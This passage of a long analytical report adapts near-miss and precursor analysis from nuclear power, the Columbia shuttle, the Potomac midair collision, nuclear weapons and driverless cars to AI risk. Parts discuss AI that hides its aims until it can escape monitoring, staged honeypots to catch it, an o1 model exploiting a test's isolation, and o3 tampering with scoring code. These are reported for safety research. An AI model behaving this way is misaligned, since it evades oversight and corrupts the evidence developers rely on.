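Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides one path to catastrophe into six steps, from the development of very capable systems to a permanent loss of human control. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His breakdown lets readers see which step they disagree about. But most of the steps are single facts about the future, such as whether safe systems will prove much harder to build than unsafe ones, so the breakdown can't be used like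 a reactor model, whose barriers fail at rates someone could observe.

The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is closer to nuclear practice. Assessors go through the aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and ask what hazards each could create. They trace the steps from each hazard to harm in society, and rate the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands. They must also record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

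This method produces a list of paths before the events happen, which is the path rule's most important requirement. It also lets a critic challenge a particular assumption instead of a general impression. But its likelihoods depend heavily on expert judgement, and the dispute over the Browns Ferry fire showed how far such judgements can diverge even when experts have real pumps to examine.

An AI case would be even less certain. Suppose an agent obtained access that nobody had granted. This could lead to a catastrophe only if the monitor failed to detect it, staff didn't notice in time, and the access was enough to cause mass harm.

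| Remaining step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses the agent | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Staff do not notice in time | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Access is enough for mass harm | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Conditional probability of catastrophe | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³ |

Either column is defensible, but the results differ by a factor of 5,000. On the nuclear scale, the low figure would barely make the event a precursor, and the high figure would make it a significant one. The steps may also depend on each other, since an agent that can deceive the monitor may also deceive the staff.

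A model this uncertain can still support comparisons. If tests show that the monitor misses twice as many agents as the developer thought, the conditional probability doubles whichever column is right, provided the other steps stay the same. The model also shows where better evidence would help most. A developer can measure its monitor's miss rate in a week, but nobody can measure how often an agent's access would be enough for mass harm. For now, AI risk models are good enough for deciding which events are precursors and which barriers were left, but not for justifying the publication of a score like the NRC's.

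### Do old events count against new models?

A developer might object that its incident record is out of date before anyone has analysed it. A reactor runs for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, so an agent's misconduct could seem irrelevant to the model on sale a few months later.

The objection is right about the model's own tendencies. A new model may have different training and weaknesses, so a rate measured on the old one should not be applied to it without new tests. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point about repaired software.

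But many barriers stay in place when a developer replaces the model. The new model may run with the same permissions and monitor, and the same staff may oversee it under the same shutdown rules. If the old model got past the monitor because nobody read the alerts at weekends, the new one can get past it the same way. It therefore helps to know whether the developer has changed the barrier that failed.

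Past failures also remain good evidence for longer than past successes. Suppose a monitor missed one in fifty attempts by last year's model. There is little reason to expect the same monitor to miss a smaller share of attempts by a more capable model. If it had caught every attempt last year, that would be weaker evidence about the new model, which may find a way round it. Developers should therefore repeat successful tests whenever the model improves, and a failure should count until they show that they have fixed its cause.

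Developers can also replace their evidence much faster than nuclear operators can. US reactors produce about seven precursors a year. If a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and exceed their authority in one of every 10,000, there will be about ten such events a day, enough to estimate the new rate within two weeks. This works only for fairly common events that the developer can detect.

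### A system that waits until it can succeed

A harder objection applies to agents that escape human control. Suppose training gives a system aims its developer did not intend, and the system can predict that revealing them would lead the developer to correct it. The system then has a reason to behave well until it has a good chance of achieving those aims. If it did so, there would be no lesser events for the method to analyse before the catastrophe. Reactors do not pose this problem, because a vessel corrodes whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

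How often a failed attempt would warn the developer before a catastrophe depends on how well the AI system can judge its chances. Suppose it acts only when it puts its chance of success at 90% or more. If its estimates are accurate, its first attempt will fail at most one time in ten. If it is overconfident and its real chance is 30%, its first attempt will fail seven times in ten. Less capable systems probably misjudge their chances more often, so their clumsy early attempts may be the best warnings developers ever get. Developers would be unwise to dismiss these attempts just because they were never likely to work.

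A developer's response to such a warning can make later records harder to interpret. If the developer trains the model until the monitor catches no more attempts, the training may have removed the tendency to misbehave, or only the attempts that the monitor can catch. The log would be clean in either case, so nobody could use it to tell a model that will never misbehave from one that is waiting for a better chance. It would be evidence only against a model that misbehaves carelessly.

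Testers can stage a false opportunity for an AI system to misbehave, for instance by leaving a password within reach and making it look as if the monitor is off. If the system tries to use the password, the testers have observed a precursor without putting anyone at risk. Leaving the password alone is weaker evidence, because the system may have detected the test.

The objection is weaker for the other paths. Misuse and theft depend on human attackers, who vary greatly in skill and patience, and many will try too early and fail. There is therefore much more likely to be a record of failed attempts before one succeeds.

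Even for a system that waits, a developer can examine the barriers without knowing what the system intends. A monitor that was switched off for a weekend is a precursor whether or not an agent took advantage of it. The developer can also ask people or another model to try to get past the monitor. If they succeed in 20 of 200 attempts, the monitor is weak against opponents of that skill, however well the deployed system has behaved. Such tests can support a claim that the barriers would stop a system that tried to escape them, but a claim that the system would never try needs other evidence, such as an understanding of what its training has produced.

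## How organisations misread near misses

People can find a real precursor reassuring, so recording the right ones is not enough. A part that cracked but held may seem strong to one engineer and close to breaking to another. NASA's managers had to choose between these two views after many space shuttle flights, and they usually chose the reassuring one.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

The shuttle launched attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, whose heat shield was fragile. But the tank shed foam from the first flight, in 1981. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. For two decades no strike destroyed a shuttle, technicians replaced the damaged tiles after landing, and managers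 came to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

During a space shuttle launch in October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that joined the shuttle to its fuel tank and dented a metal ring on one of the boosters. Managers asked engineers to study the problem but kept flying. Two flights later, on 16 January 2003, foam from the same place hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

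Investigators identified six earlier flights that had lost foam from that part of the tank. All six returned safely, but with so few flights, the 95% upper bound on the risk was still 39% per foam loss. Their safe return was therefore only weak evidence that such losses were tolerable.

Psychologists call one part of this mistake *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with heart disease. The students knew that 8% of patients died from the operation. They rated the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

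The other part builds up over many events and changes the standard people use to judge the next one, whereas outcome bias can distort the judgement of a single event. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the loss of an earlier shuttle, the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights. The design allowed no such damage, but each safe return made engineers and managers more willing to accept it, until a seal failed in January 1986.

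### Experiments on lucky escapes

For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission, who had skipped some checks under time pressure. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed because of a design flaw, and a third group that the flaw caused trouble but luck saved the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

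A second set of experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between driving a Mars rover through bad weather and stopping to wait. Everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

People with the extra paragraph felt safer, but they did not necessarily give a lower probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that the results did not fit well with the explanation that people were sensibly treating a survived storm as evidence that storms are survivable.

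The effect also appears in more ordinary decisions. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that people who read about earlier hurricanes that had spared a home by chance were less willing to buy flood insurance. In a second study, people who read about such near misses were less willing to evacuate.

The way someone describes a near miss can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. Suppose a hurricane leaves a house intact but brings down a tree where the family car usually stands. A neighbour could say that the house came through fine, or that anyone in the car would have died. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared these two kinds of description in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Participants, some with real experience of such hazards, decided whether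 to evacuate before a hurricane, take a cruise in the storm season, or protect an oil rig from a storm. Those who read about a disaster that did not happen took more risk than people with no near-miss information, while those who read about a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

These choices were hypothetical. They show that wording can change a decision, but not how strongly it does so in an organisation that employs engineers, answers to regulators and could lose money.

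*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) looked for the same pattern in real companies. It used records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline had fewer accidents after various kinds of event. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not measurably after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger.

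The result fits the experiments but doesn't prove that airlines ignored the quieter events. An airline that has just had an unlucky year will probably have fewer accidents in the next one whether or not it learns anything. Airlines may also have had little to learn from some of the quieter events. Still, if airlines respond mainly to frightening events, they will tend to miss barrier failures that don't frighten anyone.

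### The encounters near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was crossing the river to land on runway 33 when the two aircraft hit each other at about 278 feet.

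In March, FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB had cited 15,214 "close proximity events" near the airport before the crash. The final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), confirms the number. It covers October 2021 to December 2024 and counts every time an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. There were 944,179 airline take-offs and landings in the period, so this happened about once in 11,000. (The report prints the share as 0.004%, but its own totals give 0.009%.)

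Analysts counted the 15,214 events from stored radar data only after the crash, although people often describe them as a log that officials ignored. The larger figure also sounds worse than it is, because many of the encounters probably involved visual separation. Under this practice, a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner was allowed to keep clear by eye, with no minimum distance.

The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss. If each had a 1% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a collision about every four years on average, but still a 43% chance that none of the 85 ended in one.

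Other warnings did exist before the crash. From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots filed 85 confidential reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport (the match with the other 85 is a coincidence). But nobody combined the reports with the radar data, and each organisation had a different part of the evidence:

| Who | What they had | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic branch | Radar data, an automatic risk detector, controllers' and pilots' reports | Did not identify the risk of a collision |
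| ASIAS, the FAA's data-sharing programme | Airlines' recordings and access to the risk detector's data | Some risk near two bridges, but not beside the airport |
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and cockpit collision warnings | No heightened risk |
| US Army | Its own reporting system, with no near misses in the area | No problem on record |
| Controllers in the tower | Daily experience and a near miss in 2013 | The route should move |

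The Army's empty log was a sign of poor detection. In the NTSB's presentation on the safety data, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) attributes the empty log partly to low participation in voluntary reporting. The Army also did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. Radar data for the 13 months before the crash suggest that 260 of 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off a collision warning in an airliner, because nobody told them.

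A cockpit system tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close, but not below about 900 feet, where a wrong instruction could be dangerous. Airliners landing at Reagan National crossed Route 4 below that height, so their pilots got no such instructions there. The airport had 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which would have made it seem safer than most to anyone who relied on that comparison.

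The FAA's automatic detector did better, flagging 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for people to review. But the reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. Two aircraft could pass very close under visual separation without anyone breaking a rule, so a legal encounter could still be a precursor.

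### Why Route 4 stayed where it was

Controllers had seen the danger more than a decade before the 2025 collision. On 24 May 2013, a regional jet broke off its landing to avoid a helicopter in the same place, in circumstances The Air Current calls nearly identical. Controllers then formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 inland, away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity-of-government reasons. The NTSB could not find a written record of the proposal or any reply.

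In 2022 the group tried again, asking only that the helicopter chart mark three places with a high risk of collision, including the one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office refused because its rules used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the chart every year, but could not produce documents showing that it had.

This history answers much of the objection that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because the controllers described how the accident could happen and proposed a remedy before it did. They had no power to move the route, and the officials who did have that power did not act. The NTSB included this failure to act on recommendations in its finding of probable cause. After the crash, the FAA closed that part of Route 4, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause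 and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

Meanwhile, success had changed how people worked. Visual separation let controllers handle more traffic than the standard distances allowed, and it became the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers began to approve it as early as possible. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered a traffic warning before seeing the aircraft if he knew it was far away. The NTSB describes this drift as normalisation of deviance. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that controllers found it harder to notice when visual separation was failing because it had worked so often.

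On the night of the crash, the helicopter's instructor twice said he had the jet in sight. The NTSB concluded that his crew never knew they were about to collide. The controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. An automatic conflict alert had sounded in the tower, but controllers there heard such alerts often and many were false alarms.

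Army pilots had also drawn the wrong lesson from their own safe flights. Most of those interviewed thought that staying below 200 feet would keep them clear of aircraft landing on runway 33, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew further out over the river. One experienced pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and had met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Each time, the tower had told him to wait until the jet had passed. He credited the route with keeping him safe, and it had never occurred to him that helicopters on it could conflict with jets landing on runway 33. No written procedure required controllers to make helicopters wait, and in January 2025 the controller did not do so.

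### Nuclear weapons and a war that never started

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied an even more reassuring record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The United States had kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war. Two schools of thought explained this differently. High-reliability theorists, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, believed that organisations can run dangerous systems very safely if leaders put safety first, add backups, train people intensively and learn from mistakes. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems the parts interact so unpredictably and so quickly that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually.

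A record without a catastrophe was consistent with both theories, because even Perrow expected accidents to be rare. Sagan therefore worked out what each theory implied about events short of catastrophe, such as whether backups would help and whether commanders would learn from close calls. He then searched declassified military records and interviewed people involved. He considered nuclear forces a hard test for Perrow's theory, because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful.

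He found many more close calls than the public record had suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a faulty connection meant that the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off sounded instead. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

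In another case, a safeguard created a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could check whether the radar was still standing if contact was lost. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the bomber crashed near the base carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, which might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

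Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Backups sometimes added new ways to fail, and secrecy and fear of blame kept units from learning. Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability researcher, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned the work of La Porte's group into a theory it had never proposed. The group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, but had not claimed that their practices rule out accidents.

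La Porte's objection weakens the case for treating the two theories as rivals more than it weakens Sagan's evidence. A defender of the safeguards could add that the layers worked as intended, because every close call ended without a nuclear explosion. Sagan also searched for close calls and had no count of uneventful days, so his cases cannot show how often close calls occurred. But one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a certain failure cannot happen, and Sagan found several such cases even though no catastrophe had occurred.

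### Telling a working barrier from luck

To decide whether a near miss is reassuring, an investigator needs to know **whether a barrier designed for the purpose stopped it, and how many barriers were left.**

| Near miss | What prevented the harm | Designed to do so? | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent towards Dulles, October 1974 | The aircraft happened to stay above the mountain | No | Almost nothing |
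| Foam strike, October 2002 | The foam hit a booster and not the wing | No | No way to repair a wing in orbit |
| Volk Field, October 1962 | An officer improvised with a car | No | The pilots' judgement and the rules on firing |
| Reagan National, May 2013 | The jet broke off its landing | Yes | Last-second evasion |
| Crystal River reactor, February 1980 | The operator left the emergency pumps running | Yes | The containment building |

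At Crystal River, the pumps worked and another barrier remained, but the event was only partly reassuring because an electrical fault had already made the instruments fail. A near miss can be evidence for the barrier that held and against the ones that failed before it. A single success is also only slight evidence for a barrier. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of a second success after one is only two in three.

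Improvised rescues like the one at Volk Field are harder to classify because, as high-reliability researchers would rightly say, skilled people who can improvise are part of what makes a system safe. The NRC's conditions for crediting a rescue by a plant's crew, such as training and a written procedure, offer a practical way to decide. By that standard, the officer's drive was luck, because nobody could count on him to be there the next time.

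Applying the test to a large set of encounters can change what a clean record means. Suppose helicopters and airliners pass close to each other 1,000 times without a collision. In 990 cases the helicopter pilot saw the airliner and turned away, and in the other ten neither pilot saw the other aircraft and they missed by chance. If all 1,000 encounters count as successes, the estimated chance of a collision is below 0.3% per encounter. But the barrier failed ten times, and ten failures without a collision are consistent with a chance of up to 26% that the next failure will end in one. The FAA could not have sorted the 15,214 encounters this way from its radar data alone, because the data did not show whether the pilots were using visual separation or had seen each other.

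## What records of AI near misses exist

Investigators can tell whether a barrier or luck prevented an accident only if someone recorded what happened in each event. In AI, the longest such record comes from driverless cars, because California has required companies to report on their road tests since 2014.

### When the test driver took over

Companies that test driverless cars in California need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under the 2014 rules, they reported every year how far their cars had driven and how often the cars had *disengaged*. A car disengaged when its software switched off after detecting a failure, or when the test driver took over for safety. Some disengagements were near misses in which the test driver was the last safeguard against a crash, but many others were precautions.

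Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. The California DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it did not design the reports for that purpose. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they take over 100 times, preventing five crashes. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 20 times, preventing ten crashes. The second company drives five times as many miles per disengagement, but its software would have crashed twice as often. A company could also improve its rate by testing on quieter streets, or by asking its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

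The disengagement reports also left out most of the driving. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It did not have to report disengagements when driving under its deployment permit, which allows it to carry paying passengers. All companies' test cars covered a total of about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

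In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that drop disengagement reports. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with routine caution. Companies must now report how far their cars drive, when a test driver takes over after a system failure, when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic, and when a test car brakes hard. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above half the acceleration of gravity for half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

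Like an airline's flight-data monitoring, the braking rule does not depend on people being candid. But it covers only cars with a testing permit, so it stops applying once a company starts carrying large numbers of passengers.

The rule on system failures may also leave out some real near misses. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist, the company might decide that nothing malfunctioned and not report the event. The old rule would have counted it, along with many trivial ones.

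Until now the DMV has learned about stuck cars only from the news and social media. In 2023, San Francisco officials counted emergency calls about them but thought the calls covered only a fraction of the cases, since many cars got stuck late at night, when few people were around. The DMV should learn of a larger share of cases from the new reports, but a car counts as stuck only if a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, so the reports will leave out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then leaves by itself.

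### The federal crash record

Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Under the current version, in force since June 2025, a driverless-car company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. It must report lesser crashes monthly if they probably did more than $1,000 of damage, or if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The order applies if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it still covers crashes in which the software handed control to a person just before impact.

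In June 2026, the California State Assembly counted 927 reported crashes in the previous twelve months. Since 2021 there have been 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals include crashes that other drivers caused.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover near misses. The agency refused requests to include them because of the extra work for companies, as it explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It also refused to require mileage, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate from the federal data alone. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, which it can follow up by demanding more information, and says the order does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This approach is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since one strange crash can be enough to start an investigation.

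The number of reports also depends on how much a company learns about crashes. A robotaxi sends its operator detailed data almost at once. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also covers driver-assistance systems in private cars, whose makers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. It therefore cautions that a maker with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

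Before the 2025 revision, companies filed a report every month even if they had no crashes, so a false claim of no crashes would have been on record under the company's name. Companies now file only if they have something to report, so a missing report could mean either a month without crashes or an unreported crash.

NHTSA publishes the reports, including the company's name, in a downloadable file that it updates monthly. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of the crash as a business secret. That account is usually the best evidence of which barrier failed.

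### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to make the car safer after a crash.

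Cruise's staff briefed NHTSA by video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and another report ten days after the crash omitted the dragging too. These details come from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging.

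The contractors who assisted Cruise's cars remotely seem to have known what had happened almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that employees who knew did not tell the colleagues who had to brief regulators. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with making sure the media knew that a human driver had caused the first impact. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, judgement and coordination, and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

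California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, amid claims that the company had also misled the state about the video. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, according to Newsday. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine to defer prosecution. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 fine from the state's utilities commission. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

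The report omitted that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, so it described only a crash that a human driver had started and in which the robotaxi had braked. The dragging was the only part of the incident that revealed a serious defect in Cruise's software. An analyst who relied on the report would have counted the crash but missed the defect.

NHTSA's form made the omission easier to prove because it asked for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. If it had asked only for "a summary", Cruise could have argued that its account was short but true. The video mattered even more because the regulator had a copy within a day, whereas at Davis-Besse the evidence against the company's account was in the company's own files and did not reach the regulator as quickly.

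### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. In September 2026 it reported more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

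The figures for the first result imply about 1,030 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, which is plenty of events. There were far fewer serious crashes, the subject of the second result. An earlier version of the figures, up to March 2026, gave a reduction of 94%, or 47 fewer crashes (Waymo). This implies about 50 serious crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo over roughly 220 million miles. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82%, still a large improvement, to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

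Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the federal record, but they mostly have to trust the company's mileage figures. California's new rules will give the state its own mileage figures.

It is much harder to show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a company would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo has driven that far, but one death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two would raise it to 525 million. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would average six deaths in a billion miles, which is just few enough to show that it is safer than they are. It would therefore need nearly four times Waymo's mileage to have a good chance of showing this.

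The injury record provides some evidence about deaths, because most of the steps that lead to a fatal crash also lead to a serious one. But it might not show a rare fault that kills people without first causing many injuries.

### Who records events in general-purpose AI

Chatbots and agents have no equivalent of the federal crash file. Information about them comes from public databases, developers and outside testers. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, and editors review the submissions. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find AI events in the news. Developers publish *system cards*, which describe a new model and its safety tests, and sometimes publish reports on particular incidents. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute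 run their own tests.

| Record | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Do near misses count? | Is exposure known? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors | An account of harm or near harm | Yes | No | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | A news story | Yes, as "hazards" | No | Everyone |
| System cards | The developer | The release of a model | If the developer includes them | For some tests | Everyone |
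| Developers' incident reports | The developer | The developer's own decision | If the developer includes them | Rarely | Everyone |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator | A test of a model | Yes, mostly in staged settings | For the tests | Everyone, for the parts they publish |

The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. It lists more than a thousand incidents and names the companies involved. Most entries rely on press coverage, so the database is good at recording harm that victims can see, such as a scam that uses a faked voice. If an agent inside a developer's network used a password it had no permission to use, and an engineer stopped it, no journalist would know unless someone at the company talked. The database is therefore most likely to miss agents exceeding their authority and concealment from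 the developer, which are two of the most important kinds of precursor.

In 2024 the OECD defined an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a breach of human rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It defined an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, such as one last barrier stopping an AI agent from shutting down a hospital's computers, but the launch of a product that experts consider dangerous might also qualify. A count of hazards can therefore include events that are not near misses, and it can also rise because newspapers have become more interested in AI.

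System cards can contain better evidence, because developers can see what their models do in private tests. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 models described a hacking test in which the target computer failed to start. The model searched the network, found that the software controlling the test computers had mistakenly been left accessible, and used it to start an altered copy of the target that revealed the answer. This was a small but real precursor, because the model exploited a gap in the developer's isolation of the test. The system card includes enough detail for other developers to look for the same mistake, but it doesn't give the number of runs in which the model had a similar opportunity and didn't use it.

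OpenAI did not have to publish that story, and a less candid developer could have left it out. Judging developers by the number of such stories would therefore penalise candour, just as judging airlines by the number of incident reports penalises an airline whose pilots report readily. In 2026 several developers also published long accounts of agents that had attacked real systems, but the developers mostly chose what to include.

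Evaluators are better at reporting the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. In June 2025, METR published counts of how often OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on its tests, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. It caught the model cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of tasks and 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on another. METR noted that the model could see the scoring code on the first set. Either rate alone would have been a very poor guide to the other, and neither measures how often the model cheats when customers use it.

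Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records, and a developer can often ask them to remove confidential details before they publish. Their findings are still more independent than those in a system card, because someone other than the developer designed the test and counted the results.

Exposure should be easier to measure in AI than in aviation. A developer that runs agents on its own computers can count every run and often every request for a new permission. Developers seldom publish these numbers for real-world use, and commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding even rounded figures.

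### The precursors that laws name

Lawmakers have begun to require reports, but mostly of events that have already done harm. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law lists four kinds:

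- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

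Deception is the only kind of incident that the law requires to be reported before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of a developer's most dangerous model but had not yet used them, the law would not require a report, even though the theft would have defeated every barrier that protects the weights. It also would not require a report if an AI agent openly broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone.

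The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers theft better. The code is voluntary, but it explains how developers can meet a legal duty to report serious incidents, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Signatories that develop the riskiest models promise to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights elsewhere, even if nobody is hurt. When signatories report a serious incident, they should also include any related patterns, such as data on near misses. They don't have to report a near miss that is unrelated to a serious incident.

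New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 came close to listing precursors. It would have required developers to report theft of model weights, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's narrower definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

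The public will learn little about any particular developer from these reports. Nobody outside government will be able to look up how often a developer's model deceived it, whereas a San Francisco resident can look up Waymo's crashes from last month. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an aggregated, anonymized summary each year from 2027. The EU code does not require incident reports to be published, although signatories may have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. New York's new oversight office will also issue annual reports.

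### Proposals for confidential reporting

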